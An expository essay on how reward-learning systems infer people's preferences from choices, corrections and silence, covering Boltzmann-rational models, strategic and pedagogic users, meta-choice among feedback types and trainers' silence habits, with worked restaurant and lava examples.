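# How people respond when an AI infers their preferences from what they reveal and withhold

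## How machines learn preferences from behavior, and what changes when people know it

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person wants from what the person does. A system that does this, called a reward learner, estimates a reward function, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. These methods exist because people find reward functions hard to write down. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which must trade off arrival time against speed limits and distance from other cars. Few people could say how much weight each should get, but many could drive the car while a reward learner records their driving, or pick the better of two drives.

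Suppose Dana has an assistant that picks a restaurant and books a table whenever she eats out. She can rate its pick from one to five stars, correct it ("somewhere quieter"), or say nothing. Ratings and corrections are feedback types, which are channels through which a person can respond. Saying nothing counts as silence, whatever the reason for it. Dana knows that the assistant updates its estimate of her tastes in all three cases.

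Real systems already infer preferences from users' behavior. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, built an assistant that scores each exchange by the user's next message. Words such as "redo" lower the score and "thanks" raises it. They reason that a user who carries on without correcting anything is probably content. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, treat requests such as "make it shorter" as noisy evidence of a hidden preference, and average many of them into an adjustment that steers a language model's later answers to the same user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, at the company behind the coding tool Cursor, describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they turn users' responses into a training signal for a coding model and release a new version as often as every five hours.

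### Inference from choice

These systems work in quite different ways, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that many reward-learning methods share one structure. The learner treats whatever the person did as a choice that was roughly the best available.

To infer preferences from behavior, a machine needs a choice set, meaning the options the person chose from. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when someone picks one of two videos of a robot. Often they are implicit. A person who switches a robot off had two options, switching it off or doing nothing, so the machine should count the button press as a rejection of doing nothing.

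The learner also needs a mapping from each option to an outcome, which Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function. A reward function scores outcomes, so a button press or a sentence has no score until the learner links it to an outcome. Pressing the off switch maps to whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone maps to the robot finishing what it was doing. Dana's "somewhere quieter" maps to a range of possible dinners in quieter rooms.

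The last ingredient is a model of how reward turns into choice. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(choice | reward) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely, so a choice carries no information. When β is large, the person picks the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for options that are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best, and that the choice is otherwise unpredictable.

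The learner then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

Each candidate reward function becomes more or less probable according to how well it predicted the choice. Suppose the assistant offers Dana a cheap noodle bar and an expensive bistro, and considers her equally likely to be thrifty or lavish. If she is thrifty, the noodle bar is worth 1 to her and the bistro 0; if she is lavish, the values are reversed. With β = 1, a thrifty Dana picks the noodle bar with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a lavish Dana picks it with probability 0.27. If she picks the noodle bar, the assistant's estimate that she is thrifty rises from 50 to 73 percent. With β = 3, it would rise to 95 percent. If β stays at 1 and she picks the noodle bar at five dinners in a row, the odds that she is thrifty reach e⁵ to 1, about 148 to 1, which is over 99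 percent.

What a choice reveals depends heavily on the choice set, the options the person had, which the learner often has to guess. If the bistro had no free table that night, the noodle bar was Dana's only option. Both hypotheses then predicted her choice with certainty, so the estimate should not have changed. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk when choice sets are implicit. They also point out that a user who can give several types of feedback chooses among those types too, which they call the meta-choice.

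### The assumption that behavior ignores the learner

The Boltzmann formula accounts for Dana's tastes, options and reliability, but not for what she expects the assistant to do with her answer. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe this as an assumption that behavior is exogenous, meaning that a person's reaction to a recommendation depends on the person and the recommendation, not on the algorithm that produced it. Under that assumption, skipping a video is evidence of how much the person likes that video. But a Facebook user may leave an interesting post unclicked because she expects clicking to bring a flood of similar posts. Cen and colleagues call a user naive if she responds as though no algorithm were learning from her, and strategic if she considers how her response will affect what the platform shows her later.

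In the restaurant case, suppose Dana thinks the assistant looks harder for bargains when it considers someone thrifty, and she would accept a few dull dinners to get those bargains. She then picks the noodle bar five times whether she is thrifty or lavish, so her choices carry no information about which she is. The correct probability that she is thrifty is still 50 percent, but an assistant that applies the formula unchanged arrives at 99 percent, as before.

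Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found across five studies that people changed their behavior to instill habits they wanted in an AI. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split of a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. According to a summary from WashU, the researchers' university, players who thought they were training an AI held out for fair splits more often, even when this cost them money. The stakes were only one to six dollars, but an AI that treated those refusals as ordinary bargaining would have misjudged what the players would accept when they weren't training an AI.

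Beliefs about the algorithm matter as much as awareness of it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) argues that what people choose on a platform depends on their interests, how they think the algorithm works, and whether they look ahead. Two users with the same tastes will therefore make different choices if they have different ideas about how the algorithm works. Switching to a signal that users don't know about helps only for a while. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that notices selective "likes" and starts measuring how fast people scroll instead. Once users find out, they can change how they scroll.

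Researchers disagree about how often users behave strategically. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users through an online labor market, and nearly 60 percent reported deliberately curating their feeds to influence later recommendations. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a survey of research problems in recommendation, predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically. The disagreement is partly about what counts as strategic. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, strategic behavior includes giving false answers to a system's questions and resisting a system that pushes content regardless of the user's interests. Someone who "likes" a clip to get more of the same may be doing neither. The 60 percent figure is also self-reported, and it doesn't show how much curating changes the data a platform collects.

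Tests of the newer assistants do little to settle the matter because they used simulated users. Wang and colleagues used 40, and Hao and colleagues had a language model play people with set preferences. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that a user's follow-up is, on average, an attempt to get a more satisfying next response. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants the current answer fixed, but it fails for someone who will accept a worse answer now to shape later ones.

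### Error is different from strategy

People also choose badly for reasons unrelated to the learner, and the Boltzmann model allows for some of them. At β = 1, a thrifty Dana picks the bistro about a quarter of the time, through haste or inattention. These mistakes average out over enough dinners, but strategic behavior doesn't, because people are choosing signals for their effect on what the learner will infer and do later.

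*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes honest from strategic labelers in systems that train on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. In its model, an honest labeler produces noisy labels from their true reward function, while a strategic labeler picks a different, manipulated reward function and labels from that. The random error is of the same kind in both cases, so the strategic labeler looks just like an honest person with other tastes, and more labels only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong reward function.

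Some systematic errors are not strategic. Milli considers temptation, in which people act against what they would want on reflection. If Dana orders dessert every night and regrets it, her orders will mislead the assistant, but she would have ordered the same desserts even if the assistant were switched off.

### Why people shape their signals

A person who takes the learner into account, even just to make its estimate right, breaks the assumption that people ignore it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a game in which a human and a robot share one goal, the human's reward, and only the human knows what it is. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot observes, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49,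 two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot expecting such a person would conclude only that θ is below one half, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

A fully cooperative person departs from the behavior the learner expects, because doing so teaches it more, and this changes what the learner should infer from her actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that must learn from one demonstration whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to reach her destination is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. A robot that starts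 from even odds and sees someone take the pavement should therefore put the chance that grass is allowed at one in three if the person was just walking, and at zero if she was teaching.

Real people do something similar, though less neatly. Milli and Dragan drew on an experiment in which sixty participants moved around a grid of colored tiles, some safe and some costly. Those who knew that a learner would see their route, and that the learner's score would add to their own bonus, were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles. These detours are an inefficient way to reach a goal, but they can help show the learner which colors are safe.

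Other people want the estimate to be false, or at least exaggerated. Respondents told Haupt and colleagues that they "liked" things they did not like. One whose feed had turned dark would "like" animal videos and comedy for a while to make it lighter. Dana does the same if she gives one star to a tolerable but noisy bar because two stars might not make her preference clear. She could do this even if she and the assistant want the same thing, as the user and platform do in Haupt and colleagues' model. Users in that model exaggerate because the platform has to tell them apart from people with other tastes.

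A third group wants the learner to know less about them. One respondent to the same survey, who followed no hiking accounts, said with apparent satisfaction that "tiktok doesn't know i have an interest in it". Suppose Dana has stopped drinking and considers this none of the assistant's business. When it books a wine bar, she cancels by phone and eats elsewhere without correcting it. She is withholding, which means deliberately staying silent about something she could reveal. If the assistant interprets her silence as approval, it will keep booking wine bars.

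### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

In situations like this, economists call the party with private information the sender and the party that acts on what the sender reveals the receiver. Dana is the sender and the assistant is the receiver. Haupt and colleagues likewise treat users as senders and recommendation systems as receivers.

What a receiver can safely conclude depends on whether it can check the message. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, illustrate checkable messages, or evidence, with a piano. A person can prove she plays the piano by performing a sonata, but she can't prove that she doesn't play, because a pianist could also bang on the keys. Dana could prove a large restaurant budget by sharing her bank statements, but no receipt could prove that she dislikes noise. Messages that require no sacrifice and that nobody can check are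 called cheap talk, and star ratings come close to it. Many signals fall in between, such as Dana's meal at the noodle bar. Nobody can verify why she ate there, but she gave up an evening at the bistro she preferred.

An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for sending messages and one for interpreting them, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own rule. Ben-Porath and colleagues use a standard refinement, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires the receiver's beliefs to fit the sender's rule and any evidence presented. In some equilibria, messages carry no information. If the assistant ignores ratings, Dana may as well rate at random, and if she rates at random, the assistant is right to ignore her. Every cheap-talk game has such a "babbling" equilibrium, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), and informative ones can exist when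 the two sides' interests overlap to some degree. In a disclosure game, messages can be checked, so the sender may reveal the truth or keep quiet but cannot lie. Withholding can then break down through a chain of reasoning known as unraveling.

It also matters who moves first. Cen and colleagues and Haupt and colleagues both assume that the platform commits to a rule and the user learns it before deciding how to behave. Haupt and colleagues compare a platform that chooses its rule expecting users to respond to it with one that chooses its rule as if users simply consumed what they liked. They find that the user's best response to the second kind of platform is to behave strategically.

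## What the choice between kinds of feedback reveals

When Dana dislikes a booking, she can give it one star, explain what was wrong or cancel it. Her choice among these is the meta-choice, and it can itself be informative. The AI can learn less from a cancellation if her app has only a cancel button than if she could also have typed "somewhere quieter".

The simplest way to combine several feedback types ignores what a person's choice of type reveals. The learner treats each piece of feedback as a separate choice from its own list of options and updates its estimate after each one. Jeon and colleagues consider this reasonable when the designer decides which type to ask for, say demonstrations first and comparisons later, because the person then considers only one type at a time. It fails when several types are available together, because the person's other options affect what she does. Jeon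 and colleagues make an exception for behavior that wasn't meant to communicate. A robot can infer from an untrodden carpet that people avoid walking on it, whatever buttons the robot has.

### Two stages of choice

Jeon and colleagues' solution is to model the person as choosing twice. She first picks a feedback type and then picks a particular piece of feedback within it, such as one correction out of the many she could make. Both stages use the Boltzmann model. The formula for the first stage is:

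P(type i | reward) = exp(β₀ × expected reward of type i) ÷ sum of exp(β₀ × expected reward of type j) over all available types j

β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the better type of feedback. A type's expected reward is the average reward of the outcomes its options would lead to, weighted by how likely she is to choose each option in the second stage. The probability of a particular correction is the probability that she corrects at all, multiplied by the probability that she picks that correction from the ones available.

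Each type of feedback also has its own β for the second stage, so the model distinguishes picking the wrong type from picking the right type and carrying it out badly, as when someone struggles to push a heavy robot arm. A person who is clumsy at corrections gets less out of making them, so the model predicts that she will use the off switch more often.

Suppose a robot is heading for a patch of "lava", the field's usual example of a hazard, and the learner assigns equal probability to lava being harmful and harmless. A person has decided to intervene. She can correct the robot, which gets it to its goal by a route that still crosses lava, or she can switch it off. Correcting is worth −2 to her if lava is harmful and +1 if it is harmless. Switching off is worth 0 either way. For simplicity, there is only one possible correction, so the only evidence is whether she corrects the robot or switches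 it off.

With β₀ = 1, she switches the robot off with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, if lava is harmful, and 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, if it is harmless. A learner that sees her press "off" should therefore raise its belief that lava is harmful from 0.50 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77. If she corrects the robot instead, the belief should fall to 0.14. A learner that ignores the meta-choice would stay at 0.50 in both cases.

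### Effort can look like preference

This calculation counts only the reward from what the robot does. But correcting a robot usually takes more work than pressing a button, and people avoid work. If the effort of making a correction lowers its value to the person by 2, the correction is worth −4 to her when lava is harmful and −1 when it is harmless. She then presses "off" with probability 0.98 if lava is harmful and 0.73 if it is harmless, so after seeing "off", the learner should assign a probability of only about 0.57 to lava being harmful. A learner that ignores effort still gets 0.77, because it treats her reluctance to do the work as evidence that she dislikes lava.

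The same learner updates too little after a correction. Someone who corrects the robot despite the effort probably has a good reason to want it to reach its goal, so the learner's probability that lava is bad should drop to 0.06, not 0.14.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may trade off reward against their own effort, and say that the model could include this. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, had raised the omission of effort as a limitation, noting that driving is easy to demonstrate, while flying a helicopter is easier to judge than to do. Adding an effort term to the formula is simple, but estimating its size is harder, because typing out a complaint takes Dana more effort on a crowded train than at her desk, and the assistant sees only that she didn't type one.

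The learner also cannot account for effort by assuming that the person is less reliable, because unreliability weakens every signal, while effort weakens the easy signal and strengthens the hard one. In the lava example, setting β₀ to 0.2 lowers the belief after "off" to the correct 0.57, but leaves the belief after a correction at 0.42, when it should be 0.06.

### What the simulations found

Jeon and colleagues tested the model in a gridworld, a small map of squares on which an agent moves toward a goal while avoiding lava. The learner had to work out how much the person cared about reaching the goal and about avoiding the lava. A simulated person could either correct the agent's path or switch it off, and the researchers moved the lava to vary which response was better. They compared a naive learner, which used only the information within each feedback type, with a "metareasoning" learner,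 which also considered the type the person had passed over. They scored both on maps the learners hadn't seen, using regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned preferences instead of the true ones.

In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching off was best. The metareasoning learner became more confident than the naive one that lava was bad. In another layout, correcting was best, and the metareasoning learner inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. The two learners did equally well when β₀ was zero, meaning the simulated person picked feedback types at random, and the advantage of metareasoning grew as β₀ rose.

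The experiment used a simulated person, who chose feedback by the same formula that the metareasoning learner used to interpret it. The results therefore show how much a learner could gain if people behaved as the model assumes. Milli's 2022 thesis presents the same tests, again with simulated people.

The metareasoning learner was also given the correct β₀, which a real learner would not have. To test how much this mattered, Jeon and colleagues fixed the simulated person's β₀ and varied the learner's assumed value from 0 to 10, averaging over 50 randomly drawn reward functions. A wrong β₀ greatly distorted the learner's beliefs when the person picked feedback types at random and the learner assumed she was choosing carefully. The distortion was very small when she showed even moderate care.

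The lava example shows why. If the person picks types at random, "off" is no evidence and the right belief is 0.50, but a learner that assumes β₀ = 5 goes to 0.99. If her true β₀ is 2.5, the right belief is 0.93, and the same learner is only slightly overconfident. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop the metareasoning assumption for people who seem to choose types poorly. Oddly, a learner could sometimes get lower regret by assuming a value other than the true β₀.

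Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry within a feedback type, where overestimating a person's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. They proved that when a person makes a mistake, the probability that the true reward function assigns to her choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes too low a β stays uncertain longer than necessary, but can recover with more feedback. The first stage of the meta-choice model has the same form, so a designer who is unsure of β₀ has reason to set it low.

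A learner could also avoid the issue by choosing the feedback type itself, since a person who only answers the question she is asked makes no meta-choice. The learner must then determine which type to ask for. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on how reliable the person is. Someone who acts almost at random will probably give an uninformative demonstration, but the learner can at least select a pair of options worth comparing. Choosing for the person also loses the information her own choice would have revealed.

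### What real people do

Another of the conference's reviewers suggested testing how well the framework reflects the types of feedback people actually choose. Later studies collected several types of feedback, but the researchers assigned them. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), fifteen people taught a robot arm, and those using the combined method gave exactly two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people each give five demonstrations and five comparisons for every reward function. Their participants were close to optimal at comparisons but much worse at demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. This result supports giving each type its own β, but it doesn't show which type people would have picked.

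The formalism remains in use. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six types of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, and gives each its own choice set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same model of choice and selects the feedback that will reveal most about the reward. The meta-choice model's central assumption, that people pick the type of feedback with the best outcome for the task, still needs a direct test, because a busy person may well choose the type that takes the least effort.

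The closest evidence concerns whether people correct a robot at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise 64 trials in which a robot arm tried to place colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they liked. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following set paths. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half the participants and 25 percent for the other half.

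People failed to make a necessary correction about 11 percent of the time with the incompetent robot and 3 percent with the competent one. They also made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot, about 10 percent compared with 2 percent for the incompetent one. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, even though the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

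Everyone in that study wanted the shapes in the right holes, so a learner that attributed the difference in correction rates to different preferences would have been wrong. The two-stage formula has no term for the robot's track record. The study also supports including effort. Corrections that took more force tended to leave the shape in a more accurate position, as one would expect if people weigh precision against effort, though the correlation was weak.

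### People who teach on purpose

In the two-stage model, the person picks whichever type of feedback leads to the best outcome this time. But if she knows the learner interprets her choice, she can also use it to teach. Milli and Dragan call a person literal if she only pursues the reward and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the learner. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pragmatic learner assumes she is pedagogic.

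In the lava example, a literal learner assigns a probability of 0.77 to lava being costly after the person presses "off" and 0.14 after she makes a correction. Suppose she knows this and gains 2 units times the probability the learner assigns to the truth. She then has an extra reason to press "off" if lava is costly and to correct if it is harmless. The probability that she presses "off" becomes 0.96 if lava is costly and 0.10 if it is harmless, so a pragmatic learner that sees her press "off" should assign 0.91 to lava being costly. After the same button press, the learner should therefore assign 0.57 if she finds corrections tiring, 0.77 if she cares only about the outcome, and 0.91 if she is also teaching.

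People change their behavior when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, including the colored-grid one in which teachers took detours. In both, people who were teaching departed from ordinary behavior in the ways that a model of deliberate teaching predicted. Standard algorithms, which are built on the assumption that nobody is teaching, also learned more from the teachers than from people who were just doing the task.

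If a literal learner already benefits from teaching, a learner that expects to be taught might benefit more. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out what happens when each side anticipates the other. The person in their model wants only to get the task done, but she knows the robot will help more if it understands her goal, so she considers how each action will affect its beliefs. The robot assumes she reasons this way when it interprets her actions. The solution is an equilibrium between her strategy and the robot's.

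In one example, a person cooking with a robot wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot misses what she means. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it concludes that she wants soup. With four possible recipes and β = 5, simulated pairs of pedagogic people and pragmatic robots cooked the right dish 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for pairs in which the person ignored the robot's beliefs and the robot took her actions literally. At β = 1, which makes people's choices very noisy, the figures were 29 and 24 percent.

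In each of those comparisons, the robot had the right model of the person. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a person and a robot can both reason well and still follow different conventions. If a person has a red button and a blue button for requesting red and blue objects, pressing the button that matches the object's color is a stable convention, but so is pressing the other button. The mathematics doesn't favor either convention, though people usually settle on the obvious one.

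### Which mismatch costs more

A real learner often won't know whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan proved that, whenever the person and the learner share the same payoff, the four possible pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a pragmatic learner with a pedagogic person
2. a literal learner with a pedagogic person
3. a literal learner with a literal person
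4. a pragmatic learner with a literal person

The proof compares each pairing with the next one in the ranking. The pragmatic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pairing is at least as good as the second. The second is at least as good as the third because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal learner in a way that leaves the pair no worse off. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result.

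Adding payoffs to Milli and Dragan's grass example shows what each pairing earns. Suppose the robot later comes to a shortcut across the grass, worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, while the pavement is worth 0. After seeing someone use the pavement, a literal learner, which still gives grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed, tries the shortcut. A pragmatic learner stays on the pavement. With even odds that grass is allowed, the average payoffs are:

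| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 1 | 1 |
| Pragmatic learner | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Pairing a pragmatic learner with a literal person gives the worst result, because the learner treats an ordinary walk on the pavement as a deliberate warning. Milli and Dragan conclude from the ranking that the literal learner is the safer choice when the designer is unsure. But the ranking compares payoffs without showing how much a designer loses by choosing the wrong learner. In this example, the designer loses 0.5 by wrongly choosing the literal learner but only 0.25 by wrongly choosing the pragmatic one, so the pragmatic learner is the better choice as long as more than a third of people teach.

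The stronger argument for the literal learner comes from the colored-grid experiment. Milli and Dragan had each kind of learner infer from people's routes which of eight reward functions each person was following. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with pedagogic ones. Even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic learner did slightly worse than the literal one, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

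Part of the reason is that people told to teach don't all teach the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model was the better fit for only 70 percent of them, and the literal model fitted the rest better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, while the literal learner's barely changed. The pragmatic learner was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways.

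A more accurate model of the teachers did not fix this. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior predicted their moves far better than either model alone, but a pragmatic learner that used it was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting behavior from preferences is a different task from inferring preferences from behavior. If only one reward function could lead to a certain route, seeing that route identifies the reward function, even if the model predicted the route's frequency badly. Inference is harder when several reward functions could produce the same route, and the model that predicts best overall can still do worse on those routes.

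They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them assume more about their teachers. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tried something similar in *What Do You Think I Think?*. Teachers have to guess what a learner already knows and can get it wrong. In the study, 30 people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue in the other. A teacher with that rule in mind may keep placing red and blue cards, which seem relevant, and forget to include cards that would show the rule isn't about shapes.

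One version of the learner tracked what the teacher probably thought it knew. When the teacher seemed mistaken, it sent her a message such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", followed by the alternative it had not yet ruled out. Teachers then chose significantly more informative cards than they did with learners that did not model their beliefs. Milli and Dragan warn about relying on a detailed model of the teacher, as this learner does. But it uses the model to decide what to tell her, and she can correct it if it has misread her. A pragmatic learner that misreads a silent demonstration gets no such correction.

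### The assumption of shared aims

All these models assume that the person and the learner want the same thing. In the meta-choice model, people pick the type of feedback that is best according to the reward the robot should pursue, and in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, both sides want the same dish. Milli and Dragan's proof also depends on this assumption, because its second step holds only if the learner gains whatever a pedagogic person gains by adapting to the learner.

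If the person in the lava example just wants the robot out of the room, she will press "off" whether or not lava is bad. The right belief is then 0.50, but the literal learner moves to 0.77 and the pragmatic learner to 0.91. The pragmatic learner is further off because it assumes she is trying to help it learn.

The experiments with people used money, such as the shared bonus on the colored grids, to align participants' aims with the learner's. Callaghan and colleagues paid teachers more for stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule, and the people supervising the robot arm expected extra pay for each success. Dana has no such bonus, and she would rather the assistant never worked out that she has stopped drinking.

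## What the absence of feedback reveals

The meta-choice model covers people who respond in some way, but people often don't respond at all. For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to mark each move in recorded Pac-Man games as correct or bad. On average they stayed silent 30 percent of the time, even though the game paused after every move to let them answer.

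A simple learner might count praise as +1, criticism as −1 and silence as 0. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that a zero gives the learner no clear direction. It could repeat the action, because 0 is better than −1, or try another, because that might earn +1. The right choice depends on how the person gives feedback. Many dog trainers give treats for good behavior and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If an owner only scolds, silence probably means the dog has done well.

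### A model of the silent trainer

The same group's fuller study, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), models this. The learner takes an action, and the trainer judges whether it was correct, making a mistake with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise gives a punishment.

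Silence can follow a correct action in two ways. Either she judged it correctly and said nothing, which has probability (1 − ε)μ₊, or she misjudged it and said nothing, which has probability εμ₋. The same reasoning applies to incorrect actions, so:

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the trainer is "reward-focused", with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. She rewards nine in ten of the actions she thinks are correct and ignores nine in ten of the others. Silence then follows a correct action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and an incorrect one with probability 0.86. After silence, a learner should lower its belief that the action was correct from 0.50 to 0.14. If the trainer is "punishment-focused", with the two values of μ swapped, the learner should raise that belief to 0.86. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally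 likely after correct and incorrect actions, and the belief should stay at 0.50.

Unlike silence, a reward or punishment means the same thing whatever the trainer's habits. A reward always raises the learner's belief that the action was correct to 95 percent, because μ₊ cancels out of the calculation. A learner that is wrong about a trainer's habits therefore misreads only her silences, but those errors build up quickly. After a reward-focused trainer has twice said nothing about the same action, the probability that it was correct is about 3 percent, while a learner that thinks she is punishment-focused would put it at 97 percent.

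### How people train

To see which habits people have, Loftin and colleagues had them train an animated dog to chase rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. They called a trainer balanced if she responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones, and inactive if she responded to fewer than half of each. The table shows the number of training sessions of each kind, first for volunteers and then for paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead.

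| Strategy | Usually responds to | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | correct and incorrect actions | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | correct actions | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | incorrect actions | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | neither | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers were reward-focused in 55 percent of sessions and the paid workers in only 11 percent. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training communities, and in the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers earned a bonus if their agent learned well, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. The agent's appearance made no significant difference. A learner that had learned how to interpret silence from the volunteers would have treated many of the workers' silences as criticism when they meant little.

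### Learning the trainer's habits

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs the values of μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. For each situation, it stores the probability that each possible action is correct. After every response, including silence, it multiplies each probability by how likely that response would be if that action were correct.

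The second, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits as it goes. It starts by treating all values of μ₊ and μ₋ as equally likely. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is correct in some situations, it can check whether silence there tended to follow correct or incorrect actions. It then uses this to interpret silence in situations where it has had little explicit feedback. If I-SABL were certain its trainer was the reward-focused one described above, it would count each of her silences against an action about 60 percent as much as a punishment.

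The researchers tested both algorithms on a grid with 192 possible target behaviors and a simulated trainer. The table gives the average number of steps each algorithm took to identify the right behavior. "Failed" means the algorithm didn't identify it in most runs.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
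| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | failed | 51 |

SABL ignores silence when it assumes a balanced trainer, and this more than doubled the time it needed with the other two kinds of trainer. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's real strategy was much worse, because the learner then treated the trainer's silence after each mistake as approval. I-SABL avoided both problems, but the test favored it because it had only three strategies to choose from and the simulated trainer always used one of them.

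The volunteers also trained real learners. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical score. That result doesn't measure the value of interpreting silence, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer and ignored silence. The second study tested this by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps. It was no faster at reaching half or three-quarters of the task, as expected of a learner that first has to work out the trainer's habits. Only 26 people completed a session in that study, and most had trained dogs, so they tended to be the reward-focused trainers with whom I-SABL has the most to gain.

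Habits can also change during training. In about 85 percent of sessions in the first study, participants used the same strategy in both halves. But one participant said she rewarded every correct move at first, then only at random as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Her silence therefore indicated a mistake early on but almost nothing later. I-SABL cannot represent that change because it gives early and late silences the same weight.

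### Why people say nothing

In this model, a trainer's silence depends only on whether she thinks the action was correct. Dana has more reasons than that for not rating a dinner:

- She liked it and saw no need to say so.
- She disliked it and expected the assistant to take the hint.
- She was talking to a friend and never saw the request for a rating.
- She had an opinion, but it wasn't worth the effort of typing.
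- She didn't want the assistant to know what she thought.

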